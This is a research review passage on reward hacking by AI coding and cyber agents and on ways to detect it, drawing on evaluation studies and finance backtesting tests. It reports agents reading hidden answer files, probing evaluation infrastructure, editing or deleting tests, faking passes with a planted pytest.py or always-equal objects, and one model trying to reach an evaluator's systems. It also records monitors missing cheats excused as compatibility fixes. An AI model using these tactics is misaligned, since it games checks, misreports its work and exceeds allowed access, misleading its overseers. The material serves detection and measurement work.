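Models solved more challenges honestly when told not to cheat, presumably because some had looked up answers they could have worked out. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that the prompts also shifted some cheating from web search to infrastructure probing (trying to read flags or evaluation files in the agent's own workspace). Seven models that hadn't done this without a rule did it under the strictest prompt. But each model attempted each challenge only once per prompt. The increase in probing from 15 to 20 cases in about 500 attempts could easily be chance, while the fall in web cheating is much more certain.

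A model that aims at the reward would cheat less under the strictest prompt, because the threat of failure changes what it believes about its reward. A model that simply follows instructions would also cheat less, because the prompt makes the designer's wishes clearer, so the drop in cheating fits either explanation. Cheating had already fallen by almost half when the prompt stated the rule without a threat. In seven cases under the strictest prompt, a model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it, which neither explanation predicts.

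The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave explicit limits to the models it tested in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Every model sometimes tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks, and when asked afterwards, models described their actions as wrong less than half the time. One task was impossible because of a configuration mistake. The model kept looking for a way around it and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which goes far beyond repeating a familiar trick. AISI found no clear relationship between capability and cheating, and concludes that the details of training, including alignment training, substantially shape the behaviour. This is plausible, but the data don't show which details matter.

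The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI found a cheating rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. In Dreadnode's audit, the same model tried to cheat on 56.5% of tasks without a rule and 8.7% under the strictest prompt. Readers can therefore learn little about a model from a single cheating rate unless they know the tasks and instructions.

Newer models score much lower on some tests. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the tracker's reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios and that rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that Anthropic's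 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%. The test also counts behavior that doesn't involve leaks. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a file that another team was using.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, describes quick tests of Fable 5.2 in environments with planted shortcuts. It cheated in almost none of them, and its average rate was about 10%, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. In one environment where it did cheat, adding a sentence that said the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its rate from 34% to 7%. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

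A model seeking an evaluator's approval would respond this way, but so would one that took the sentence as a hint that shortcuts were unwelcome. peralice calls the work very tentative, and tried only the sentence that seemed most telling from earlier tests. As a control, peralice ran Fable 5.2 on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader and no planted shortcut. The model exploited the flaw by doing an unusual amount of its work outside the part of the program that the grader timed. Its near-zero rates elsewhere may therefore reflect its ability to recognise a planted shortcut more than its honesty.

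Anthropic's audits of a related model, Claude Mythos 5.2, point to the same difficulty. In 43% of the audit transcripts, a judge linked a concrete choice the model made to internal signs that it was treating the situation as a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

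### Exploits that agents copy without training

A model may also learn an exploit from its context, without any change to its weights. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer. The rules told agents not to special-case tests and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

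Within the same conversation, the behaviour carried over to a new problem that had an empty record. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. A few lines in a file produced this difference, but an observer who saw only the second problem might conclude that training had taught the model to look for exploits.

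Starting a new conversation is a good way to separate the two explanations, because an exploit learned in training is in the weights and would remain. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect had disappeared. The carry-over also depended on the setting. In networks of 256 agents, where no submission carried an "accepted" label, cheating spread on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

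Vaid considers whether the agents copied the cheat because the "accepted" label acts as permission or because the record supplies a method that works. Both seem to matter. Adding a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate reduced copying from 96% to 68%. The agents therefore responded to information about what the system accepts, as reward-seeking models would. But most still copied a cheat they knew had been penalised, which is hard to explain if they were aiming only at the reward.

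Copying can't account for all the cheating in released models, because Dreadnode's agents worked in isolated workspaces with no teammates to imitate. Although the models' weights were fixed, earlier training may have made some more likely to copy than others. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, although it took about 30% of the shortcuts in peralice's environments.

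### Tracing cheating back to a training leak

None of these audits can trace the cheating to a particular leak, because outsiders don't know which training environments leaked or how often each leak earned a reward. The form of an exploit is also an unreliable clue to its origin. An agent that searches the web for a solution might have learned to do so from a forecasting environment with a poor date filter, from a coding environment with a readable answer file, or from ordinary text about how people solve such challenges. It might also have treated searching as allowed. A low cheating rate is ambiguous too, since later safety training may have suppressed a habit in the situations it covered.

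To establish that a leak is the cause, researchers need to train the same model with and without it, then test both versions in fresh conversations on tasks with different leaks. Khalifa and colleagues' run with the exploits removed from the traces is a small example of the training step. Only the developer can run this experiment on a large released model. In an alignment assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment this severe, and wrote that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage misaligned behaviour. Training the same model on the original and repaired versions of such an environment, with everything else unchanged, would show how much of its cheating came from the environment.

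## Detection tests from finance and whether they transfer

Training a model twice, with and without a leak, is expensive, and the developer has to find the leak first. Investment researchers have cheaper ways to check backtests. Some tests look for information from after the cutoff date, and others estimate how much of a score is luck. Researchers have since applied several of these tests to language models that forecast or design trading strategies. None of these studies tested the rewards in a training run, so any judgement about how well the tests would work there is an inference.

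### Point-in-time data and embargoes

With point-in-time data, a backtest uses the figures and the list of companies as they stood on each past date. An embargo adds a gap between the training data and the test period. Suppose a model learns to predict returns over 20 trading days, and the test period starts on 2 January. The label for a training example from 20 December depends on January prices, so the researcher leaves the last 20 trading days before the test out of the training data.

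Gençay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, built date controls into a system in which a language model designs trading strategies. The model can only combine features from an approved list, none of which uses later data. A signal from one day's prices takes effect the next day, and the system can use outside news only after a publication delay. Every 21 trading days, the system selects the 200 most heavily traded shares using only the previous 63 days of data. But it selects them from a current list of 453 companies, which leaves out most of those that have disappeared. Gençay acknowledges this survivorship bias and argues that it makes the tested strategies look better, so their failure is more convincing.

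These controls assume that leaked information comes from a dated record. Li, Wang and Ma (2026) point out in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* that a language model's memory of past prices is in its weights, where an audit of the data can't find it. Testing only on events after the model's training cutoff avoids this problem, but they consider the period since the cutoff too short for reliable conclusions.

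In a training run, the controls would need a date of first publication for every document, file and commit that the policy can reach, and an embargo between training questions. Suppose a policy trains on a question from March that resolves in September, and then on a question from April. The questions are in chronological order, but the first reward has already put information from September into the weights. To prevent this, each question's cutoff date must be later than the resolution date of every question the policy has already trained on. A long-range question therefore excludes many others from later training, because no question posed before it resolves can follow it.

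### Changing one rule of the backtest

In *When Alpha Disappears*, Zhang and colleagues measure which kinds of date error matter. They changed one rule of a clean backtest at a time and kept the data, forecasting model and trading costs fixed, so any rise in the score came from that change. They tested six conventional forecasting models, none of them a language model, on American and Chinese shares from 2016 to 2024.

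The main score is the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average return relative to how much its returns vary. In the clean backtests it ranged from −0.20 to 0.93. Two errors raised it far above that range. For a simple linear model making five-day forecasts of American shares, smoothing the data with a window that reached three days into the future added 19.4, and trading at the opening price using information from the whole day added 21.7. The other three errors, such as scaling the data with averages from the full period, never added more than 0.5.

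The researchers also altered the data from after the decision date and left the earlier data alone. The clean model's scores stayed the same, but the scores of the model with the smoothing error changed a lot. This check would transfer well to a training environment. A developer could replace the later commits in a repository with altered copies and run the same policy again. If the average reward changes by more than the normal variation between rollouts, later information is reaching the policy. The check requires no training, but it can't find a forgotten copy of the later information, because the developer has to know which files to alter.

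### Scores before and after the training cutoff

Researchers usually test whether a model has memorised outcomes by comparing its performance on events before and after its training cutoff. They treat a drop after the cutoff as a sign of memorisation. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) had language models trade five large technology stocks over six months of 2021 and six months of 2024. Relative to simply holding the stocks, three standard models did 15 to 22 percentage points worse in the later period. Three commercial models with a cutoff of January 2020 did about equally well in both. But two strategies that cannot memorise outcomes, one that buys recent losers and one that trades at random, also did 10 to 11 points worse in the later period, so much of the standard models' drop could come from the market.

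The comparison can also flag a model that has memorised nothing. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions. The largest gap was 0.061 on a score equal to the squared error of a crowd of human forecasters minus the model's. A model legitimately knows more about the weeks just after its cutoff than about the following year, and this affects the scores in the same way as memorisation. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't distinguish the two, however many questions a researcher collects.

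They propose two ways to get the missing information. If the cutoff date is known, the researcher can look for a sudden jump in error at that date, because legitimate knowledge should fade gradually while memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff. Otherwise, the researcher needs a second model that can't have memorised the outcomes but whose legitimate knowledge fades at the same rate. If the tested model's score drops by 0.05 across the cutoff and the second model's by 0.03, the estimated leak is 0.02.

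Both methods measure net leakage, since a half-remembered outcome can also mislead the model. A significant positive estimate is therefore a lower bound on how much the helpful leaks raised the score. The bound fails if the leak also changes the model's answers to other questions, as happened when Zhang and Stadie planted leaks. They trained two copies of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B, on the same news-style documents but removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. For the copy that had read the outcomes, the jump at the cutoff was 0.052, about twice the true average inflation of 0.024. About 83% of the outcomes were "no", so this copy also learned to lean towards "no", which made it do worse on later questions and enlarged the jump.

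None of four leading released models had a significant jump at its own cutoff when compared with clean models, though the test could have missed leaks smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11. One of the four, GPT-5.5, had a jump of 0.078 in a second comparison, with forecasts that two related models had made before the outcomes existed. Only 60 of the questions in that comparison came from before the cutoff.

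Zhang and Stadie also show that partial memory of an outcome gives a large share of the benefit of full memory. Under squared error, a forecast that moves halfway from its honest value to the outcome gets three quarters of the full gain. Suppose the honest forecast is 0.6 and the event doesn't happen. With the reward $1-(p-y)^2$, moving to 0.3 raises the reward from 0.64 to 0.91, and moving all the way to 0 adds only 0.09 more. Even a faint memory of the outcome could therefore raise the reward enough for training to reinforce its use.

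Developers could apply both methods to rewards on resolved questions, and they probably know their own models' cutoffs more precisely than outsiders do. But each training update can add outcomes to the weights, so they would have to test later checkpoints as well as the starting policy.

### Asking the model what it remembers

In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) measure a model's memory directly. They gave Llama-3.3-70B, an open model whose training data ends in December 2023, only a company's name, ticker symbol and a date. They asked whether the share price rose or fell that day, with "unknown" as a third option. The recall score is the total probability the model assigned to "up" and "down". Kodak's shares soared on 29 July 2020 after news of a government loan, and the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999 for that date.

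The test builds on Sarkar and Vafa's condition that forecasts must be unrelated to later shocks. Gao and colleagues assume that a contaminated forecast is

$$p = q + \gamma L u$$

where $q$ is the best forecast from the information available at the time, $u$ is the shock, $L$ is the strength of the model's memory of the case, and $\gamma$ measures how much of that memory gets into its forecasts. The recall score stands in for $L$. If $\gamma$ is above zero, the forecasts should be more accurate where recall is strong.

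To check this, they regressed each company's next-day return on the model's forecast from a news headline, the recall score, and the product of the two. A positive coefficient on the product means the forecast predicts returns better where the model recalls the outcome. The test shows whether memory contributes to the forecasts, but doesn't give the size of $\gamma$.

Gao and colleagues first tested 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023. A forecast one step better, such as "good" instead of "neutral", predicted a return 0.14 percentage points higher when the recall score was 0 and 0.30 points higher when it was 1. They then repeated the test on forecasts of companies' capital spending made from earnings call transcripts. The table gives the product's t-statistic, which is its coefficient divided by its standard error. Values above about 2 usually count as significant.

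| Forecast | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Next-day share return | 3.64 | 1.06 |
| Capital spending | 2.01 | 1.35 |

The null results after the cutoff are weak evidence. The model answered "unknown" almost every time, and its recall score for share prices stayed below 0.0001. With so little variation, the regression could hardly have found an effect even if one existed. The sharp drop in the recall score at the cutoff is better evidence, because it shows that the query measures memory. But the positive coefficient before the cutoff could still have a cause other than memory. Average recall of share prices was highest in 2020, when prices were volatile, and headlines may predict larger movements in such periods whether or not the model remembers them.

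In a training run, the query would be easy to run, because developers can read the token probabilities of their own policy. They could set aside the questions on which the starting policy already commits to an outcome, and check whether these earn more reward than similar questions. The query can't detect an outcome that the policy finds through a search tool. It also relies on the policy answering "unknown" only when it has no memory of the outcome. A policy trained with TEMPO, which penalises citing later facts, might learn to answer "unknown" while still using what it remembers.

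### Models with a strict date limit

Another approach is to train a model that has never seen the outcomes. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve small models from scratch, one for each cutoff year from 2013 to 2024. They filtered web pages by the date a crawler collected them, which is safe because a page can be older than that date but not newer. Ordinary instruction data could have reintroduced later knowledge, so they generated questions and answers from each year's pages, using only words from the source page and simple connecting words.

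To measure look-ahead bias, the researchers had the models classify 61,290 company headlines as good, bad or neutral for the share price. In the clean version, each headline went to a model with a cutoff in the year before it was published. In the biased version, the 2024 model classified them all. A rise of one standard deviation in the signal predicted a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher in the clean version and 0.330 points higher in the biased one. The paper's main figure, 0.264 points, measures how well the difference between the two signals predicts returns, not the gap between these two results.

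A date-limited model would in principle be an ideal starting policy for forecasting, since its weights would contain no outcomes from after its cutoff. But the DatedGPT models have only 1.3 billion parameters and score about 24% on MMLU, where random guessing would get 25%. Each took about 2,000 A100 GPU-hours to train. A date-limited version of a leading model would presumably cost about as much to train as the original.

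Using a small date-limited model only as the clean comparison makes the tested model's normal decline across the cutoff look like a leak. A weak model has little recent knowledge to lose, so its own score barely drops. When Zhang and Stadie replaced a well-matched clean model with the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the estimated leak rose from a statistically insignificant level to 0.055.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

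Finance has separate tests for luck. The deflated Sharpe ratio corrects for two problems, as *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) explains: researchers select the best of many trials, and real returns don't follow a normal distribution. The calculation has four steps:

1. Compute the winning strategy's Sharpe ratio, $SR$, from $T$ periods of returns.
2. Count all $N$ strategies tried, and compute the variance $V$ of their Sharpe ratios.
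3. Multiply $\sqrt{V}$ by the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The result, $SR_0$, is the score that the best of $N$ worthless strategies would reach on average.
4. Divide the winner's lead over $SR_0$ by its standard error, and convert the result to a probability:

$$DSR = \Phi\left(\frac{(SR - SR_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1 - g_3\,SR + \frac{g_4 - 1}{4}\,SR^2}}\right)$$

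Here $\Phi$ gives the share of a normal distribution below a value. The skewness $g_3$ is negative when large losses are more common than large gains, and the kurtosis $g_4$ is high when extreme returns are frequent. For a profitable strategy, negative skewness or high kurtosis increases the denominator and so weakens the evidence. Gençay requires a result of at least 0.95.

In one of Gençay's experiments, GPT-4.1 proposed a hundred strategies. The best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 from 2017 to 2021, which was 0.48 above the threshold of 1.21 for the 102 recorded trials. With five years of data, the standard error is about 0.45, so the strategy beat the threshold by about 1.07 standard errors. This gives a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.86, which is too low to pass. Over the next four years, the strategy's Sharpe ratio was only 0.18, compared with 0.60 for holding the shares.

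A short history raises the threshold Sharpe ratio. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) had 545 trials and 139 days of data, which put the threshold at a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4 when annualized.

The test assumes that the count of trials is complete and that the trials are independent. Gençay's system meets the first condition by recording every strategy automatically. For the second, *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) groups similar strategies and counts the groups. The paper also wrongly interprets a result of 40% as a 40% chance that the strategy's true Sharpe ratio is above zero. The test gives the probability of a score below the winner's if the true ratio equaled the threshold.

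### The probability of backtest overfitting

The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of trials in which the strategy that did best in one half of the historical data ranks at or below the median in the other half. To calculate it, the researcher divides the history into 16 blocks and tries all 12,870 ways of choosing eight to serve as the "past", with the other eight as the "future". If no strategy has any merit, the probability should be around 0.5.

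Gençay got 0.83 for a small search over simple strategies, so the past winner usually did worse than most of the alternatives. GPT-4.1's hundred strategies got only 0.01, even though the winner later failed. Most of the other strategies were losing money, so the winner kept its rank while losing most of its advantage. A low figure therefore means the search picks the better candidates, but even the best may be poor.

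### A strategy that sees tomorrow's return

Gençay also checked whether the tests for luck would catch look-ahead bias, by planting a strategy that used the next day's return.

| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, 2017–2021 | Sharpe ratio, 2022–2025 | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the next day's return | 34.7 | 51.5 | 1.00 |
| Holds all shares equally | 1.15 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Chooses at random | 0.06 | −0.09 | 0.46 |
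| Follows recent price trends | −0.07 | 0.01 | 0.35 |

The planted strategy passed easily, and Gençay reports that it also passed the test for the probability of backtest overfitting. Both tests are designed to detect success that doesn't repeat, and a strategy that has access to the next day's return can succeed every day. Holding back the data from 2022 to 2025 didn't expose the strategy either, because that data contained the same leak.

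A Sharpe ratio of 35 is so high that any investor would suspect this leak. Gençay chose an extreme case to show that the tests cannot detect contaminated information. A milder leak would be more dangerous in practice because it could clear the threshold with a believable score.

A coding agent that copies the fix from a later commit resembles the planted strategy. It would earn the reward with every random seed and on held-out tasks that have the same leak, so repeating the experiment would make the result look more reliable without revealing the leak.

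### A threshold that the search can lower

In the later study, where the deflated threshold was part of the search, Gençay measured how far a search could lower the threshold by adding mediocre strategies. The test replayed 12 recorded searches and inserted 30 near-copies with average scores after the first 30 trials. The plain threshold fell by a median of 0.18. Setting a minimum for the variance of the scores reduced the fall to 0.05, and a rule that the threshold can never fall prevented it. After the copies were added, a strategy passed the plain threshold in four of the 12 searches, compared with one search under each defence.

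None of the searches contained a strategy that Gençay knew to be good, so we can't tell from the study how many good strategies the defences would reject. Stopping early also prevented the trick. A rule that ended the search once the threshold had stayed at or above the best score for three trials in a row always stopped it before the copies appeared.

It is less clear that a model would find this trick without a script. Gençay showed GPT-4.1 the threshold during some searches. Near-duplicates made up 69% of the strategies when the model saw a threshold that could fall, compared with 64% when it saw one that couldn't and 65% when it saw only the ordinary results. The difference is in the direction Gençay predicted, but with three runs per condition it could easily be chance.

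A hundred trials amounted to just 6 to 8 independent ones by one measure and 10 to 32 by another, but Gençay deliberately uses the full count during the search and calculates the smaller number only after the search has ended. Near-copies make the trials more correlated, which lowers the estimated number of independent ones, so a threshold based on that number would fall even further. The same caution should apply to any detection statistic that developers build into a training reward, because training can reinforce whatever moves the statistic.

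### What carries over to training rewards

Date controls transfer best from finance. Developers of forecasting systems already use dated snapshots and filters, so the controls are clearly practical. They would presumably also stop a policy from learning to look for outcomes, but nobody has compared training with and without them. They only suit tasks with a cutoff date, such as forecasting an event or repairing an old version of a program, so they don't help with mathematics problems.

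Corrections for the number of trials suit the choice between checkpoints or training runs, although none of the finance studies tried this. Suppose a developer scores 20 checkpoints on 500 tasks, and each has a true success rate of 50%. The standard error of each score is about 2.2 points, so if the errors were independent, the best score would be about 4 points too high on average. The real inflation would be smaller because checkpoints from one run tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Counting groups of similar checkpoints instead of individual checkpoints would give a better estimate. The developer could also calculate the probability of backtest overfitting, using blocks of tasks instead of blocks of time, to see whether the checkpoint that scores best on half the tasks also does well on the other half.

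These corrections fit individual rollouts poorly. The deflated Sharpe ratio applies when somebody tries many strategies and keeps the best one. GRPO instead keeps updating the policy that produces the rollouts, so a developer has no single winning score to deflate and no obvious number of independent trials. For coding agents, Gençay suggests, but has not tested, scoring the final program on hidden tests and making the standard stricter the more candidates the agent has scored on the visible tests.

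Tests for luck would also miss a judge's consistent errors. When a policy learned to impress GPT-4o with headings and bullet points, GPT-4o's verdict on nearly every response stayed the same each time it graded that response, so the trick would pass a test for luck, as the planted strategy did.

None of these tests was designed to detect information from inside the grader. They assume that the score is a correct measurement and check whether luck or later information produced it. That assumption is reasonable in finance, because the return is what the investor wants. But a policy can get a high score by replacing its test function, which requires neither luck nor later information, and an answer key in the prompt may have no date. Changing one rule at a time could still help if the rule is whether the policy can open the grader's files, but a developer would have to suspect those files first.

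## Detection methods built for training runs

Detection methods built for training runs test whether the score can be trusted. Some compare it with a second score. Others place the policy in an environment designed to catch exploits, inspect its output, or examine how it reached its answer. Researchers have tested most of these methods on finished models or on small policies with a deliberately planted fault, so it is uncertain how well they would work in a large run with unknown leaks.

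### A second score

A held-out grader is a second, independent grader whose scores never enter training. If both graders give 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the gap between their average scores is

$$\bar r_{\text{train}} - \bar r_{\text{held}} = a - b$$

where $a$ is the share of rollouts that pass only the training grader and $b$ the share that pass only the held-out grader. If a policy averages 0.70 in training and 0.55 with the held-out grader, at least 15% of its rollouts passed only the training grader.

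Those rollouts may be exploits or ordinary mistakes that the training tests missed. Some may be correct, since a held-out grader makes errors too. In Zhang's study of weak MBPP tests, the stricter suite rejected some correct programs.

*EvilGenie* tested three coding agents (Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI) on 154 problems each. The agents could read some of the tests, but the benchmark withheld others. Of the 462 solutions, 14 passed every visible test but failed a withheld one. Human reviewers judged seven of these to be reward hacks. Of the other seven, three were heuristics that worked only for some inputs, three were correct but too slow, and one missed an unusual case.

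Five of the seven hacks came from nine problems whose tests were wrong or rejected some valid answers. On the other 145 problems, only two of the nine solutions with a gap were hacks. The gap therefore shows that the score is inflated, but somebody has to read the programs to find out why. The number of failed tests also helps, because the honest attempts each failed only one withheld test.

A held-out grader can also miss a faulty program. Three of Claude Code's heuristics passed both the visible and the held-out tests because all the tests came from the same poorly varied set. Tests written separately would be a better check than a random sample of the existing ones.

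A copied correct answer leaves no gap, so exposing the copying requires changing the leak while keeping the same grader. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* does this for a policy trained on math problems that contained the answer, disguised as an ID number. The policy scored 67.9% on problems with the leak, but only 5.7% of its answers counted as truly correct, meaning they stayed right when the ID showed a wrong answer. A copy of the model trained without the leak reached 48.4%. The 5.7% may understate the policy's ability to solve problems without the leak, because the policy also fails if it could solve a problem but copies the wrong answer from the ID.

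### Planted leaks

If a designer plants a leak, a program can record its use without a judge. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) defines each planted exploit as a function $h(o, a)$ that equals 1 when action $a$, taken after observation $o$, triggers the exploit, and 0 otherwise. A wrapper around the task receives every action, so it can compute the function exactly.

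They built such wrappers for text games such as Wordle and gave the player a simulated file system. It contained a hidden solution in some games and the game's source code, which had a bug, in others. In two-player games, the player could find the opponent's instructions or a file whose text the opponent would see on every turn. On average across 12 models, players exploited the bug in 34.8% of runs and read the hidden solution in 12.7%. They read the opponent's instructions in 17.5% and edited the text shown to the opponent in 3.8%.

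How often a model used one exploit poorly predicted how often it used another. GPT-5.4 never read a hidden solution but exploited the bug in 28% of runs. GLM-5.1 read the solution in 10% of runs and the opponent's instructions in 60%. A developer who plants only one kind of leak could easily miss a policy that exploits others.

In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) applied the idea to 89 realistic terminal and coding tasks. They added a folder called "admin" that held the reference solution and the tests, and installed file watchers to log every read or write. Five models attempted each task under five different prompts.

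| Model | No warning | General warning not to exploit a vulnerability | Explicit ban on reading the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic condition, because a developer usually doesn't know which leak to forbid. They describe their method as sound but not complete, since every alert corresponds to a real access but the log doesn't record exploits of other weaknesses. The rates are therefore lower bounds.

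The log reliably shows access, but access isn't the same as cheating. Roth and colleagues write that a note in the folder marks it as off limits, but the note printed in their appendix only describes what the files are for. In one task without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. A search through every file in the workspace would trigger the watchers even if the agent wasn't looking for a solution. Half of the first accesses under the general warning came in the first quarter of the attempt, when an agent is probably still looking around.

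Neither study trained a policy. In a training run, using a planted solution would earn reward like any other leak, so the plant could teach the exploit. It is safer to test saved checkpoints in the planted environments and never train on the results. If later checkpoints access the planted solutions more often, the policy is learning to use leaks during training, although the log can't be used to identify which training environment is responsible.

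### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made the tests contradict the task in *ImpossibleBench*. In one version, they changed a single expected value, so a function that should return 4 had to return 5 to pass. In another, they kept the correct test and added one that contradicts it. They told the agent to follow the written description and to stop if the tests were wrong. No program can pass while following the description, so the intended reward for a pass is 0 and the pass rate directly measures how often the agent exploits the tests.

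GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks from real software projects that had one changed value and 54% of those that had contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the short programming puzzles that had one changed value. In one of its more elaborate methods, GPT-5 wrote an object that counted as equal to any piece of text, so that two contradictory tests both succeeded.

These rates depend heavily on the instructions. On puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated more than 85% of the time when the prompt only told it to implement the function and leave the tests alone, but 1% of the time under the strictest prompt. An option to stop and ask for human help cut its cheating rate on the software projects from 54% to 9%, though the same option lowered Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less. GPT-5 seems to have done much of its cheating because it had no accepted way to give up.

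A pass also doesn't show why the agent broke the rule. The agent may have wanted the score or believed that the test described what the user wanted. *EvilGenie* points out that correcting a faulty test is arguably good behaviour, even where the instructions forbid it.

Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on impossible tasks whose original versions were easy, while both studies of planted leaks found more on harder tasks. These results are compatible. A planted solution takes the same effort to use whatever the task, so it becomes more attractive as honest work becomes less likely to succeed. On an impossible task, honest work never succeeds, so greater difficulty only makes the software harder to understand and the cheat harder to write.

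Roth and colleagues also ran four of their newer models on both older benchmarks. The models exploited 78–100% of the impossible tasks and at most 2% of *EvilGenie*'s. GLM-5.2 read the planted files more often than the other three but cheated least on the impossible tasks. A benchmark can't show whether training is making a policy worse if every model scores near 0% or near 100% on it, so a developer needs tasks on which the starting policy scores in between.

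### Cheating scripts that test the grader

All these environments test a policy. A developer can also test the grader before any policy has trained on it, by submitting known cheats and checking that they fail. Ghosh (2026), who works at Cygnux Labs, a company that licenses environments of this kind, requires this before release in *Signed RL Environments*. Each task comes with two honest solutions and a set of scripted cheats, and the grader must give every honest solution a 1 and every cheat a 0. Most scripts complete the task honestly and add one cheat, so that only the cheat can explain the zero.

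A separate program that the agent can't reach signs a record of every command, network request and opening of a forbidden file. After the attempt, a verifier without network access computes the reward from this record and the final state of the task's services, rather than relying on the agent's account of its work. If the task requires a report, the verifier checks certain lines against this evidence. Anyone with the record can recompute the reward.

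In one task, the agent must write a small program and truthfully report its test results, but one of the 17 tests fails even when the program is correct. The task has 22 scripted cheats, which include claiming a pass without running the tests and deleting the failing test. A second task, in which the agent must replace a leaked password-like key, has another 18 scripted cheats.

The first set of scripts missed some cheats. Trial runs and hostile reviews showed that an agent could put a file named pytest.py in its folder, which replaced the real test program and printed a passing result. In the other task, a script that broke the rules by writing the new key backwards into a file scored 1. Ghosh fixed each flaw and added a script or an automated test for it. A gate like this shows whether the grader accepts a cheat but not how often a policy would try it, and it covers only the cheats that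 somebody has thought of.

The signed record can reveal rule-breaking that leaves the final result unchanged. Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 5.5 each attempted the key-replacement task eight times, with instructions not to open a file of other services' secrets. They opened it in 11 of the 24 attempts. In each case the agent had searched the whole project for leftover copies of the old key, and the search opened every file. Some agents filtered the forbidden file out of the results, but only after the search had read it.

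This looks more like carelessness than an attempt to earn reward, since the secrets weren't needed for the search. When Ghosh added a paragraph telling the agents which files to search and warning that filtering the output made no difference, none of 24 further attempts broke the rule.

In 127 attempts at eight tasks, Opus 5.5 never took a shortcut that the grader rewarded. Ghosh cautions that a policy trained against these graders might find weaknesses that a finished model doesn't, but reports no such training run. The method still needs that test, because training is a far more persistent search for weaknesses than a reviewer can carry out.

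### Reading the solution and the transcript

*EvilGenie* also compared automatic detectors with human review. One detector flagged any agent that changed or deleted the test files. It raised six alerts, all for Gemini CLI. In five cases the agent had deleted the test script after passing, apparently to tidy up, and in the sixth it had edited the script. File checks take little compute and show exactly what changed, but all six solutions flagged here were correct.

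The other detector was a language model that read the problem and the final program. On problems with sound tests, GPT-5 in this role raised one false alarm and missed none of the known hacks. Across all problems, it missed two of 12. Both were on a problem with a wrong test. GPT-5 couldn't see the test, so a program written to satisfy it looked like an honest mistake. People mainly reviewed solutions that a detector had flagged, so hacks that escaped every detector would not count as misses.

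Even an accurate judge can raise many false alarms when exploits are rare. *EvilGenie* reports that GPT-5 wrongly flagged about 1% of honest solutions. Suppose 100 of a training run's 10,000 rollouts are exploits. A judge with the same error rates would flag about 83 exploits and 99 honest rollouts. These alerts would still be useful to a human reviewer, but a program that punished every flagged rollout would punish more honest rollouts than exploits.

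Cheating is harder to detect in larger projects. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models check for cheating by reading the full transcripts of agents that had passed impossible tasks. The models caught 86–89% of the cheating on short puzzles. On software projects, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42–50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57–65%. In one case, an agent had to replace two outdated setting names, but the altered test required the old name to take priority. The agent obeyed the test and explained this as "backward compatibility", which Opus 4 accepted.

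Developers now combine several of these checks. IQuest Research's *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on an open 320-billion-parameter model for coding and terminal work, describes three layers. Before a rollout, the team removes later Git history and files that contain solutions. During the rollout, it blocks network access and commands that would fetch an existing fix. Afterwards, fixed rules and a language model check the commands, outputs and submitted work for signs of copied fixes, hidden tests or altered scoring scripts.

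The team excludes confirmed exploits from training and writes new blocking rules from the cases it finds. It also separates the policy's mistakes from the environment's, so rollouts that fail because of a broken environment don't affect the update. The system holds back samples when the grader is at fault. The design is sensible, but the description gives no detection rates, so readers can't tell which layer catches the most exploits.

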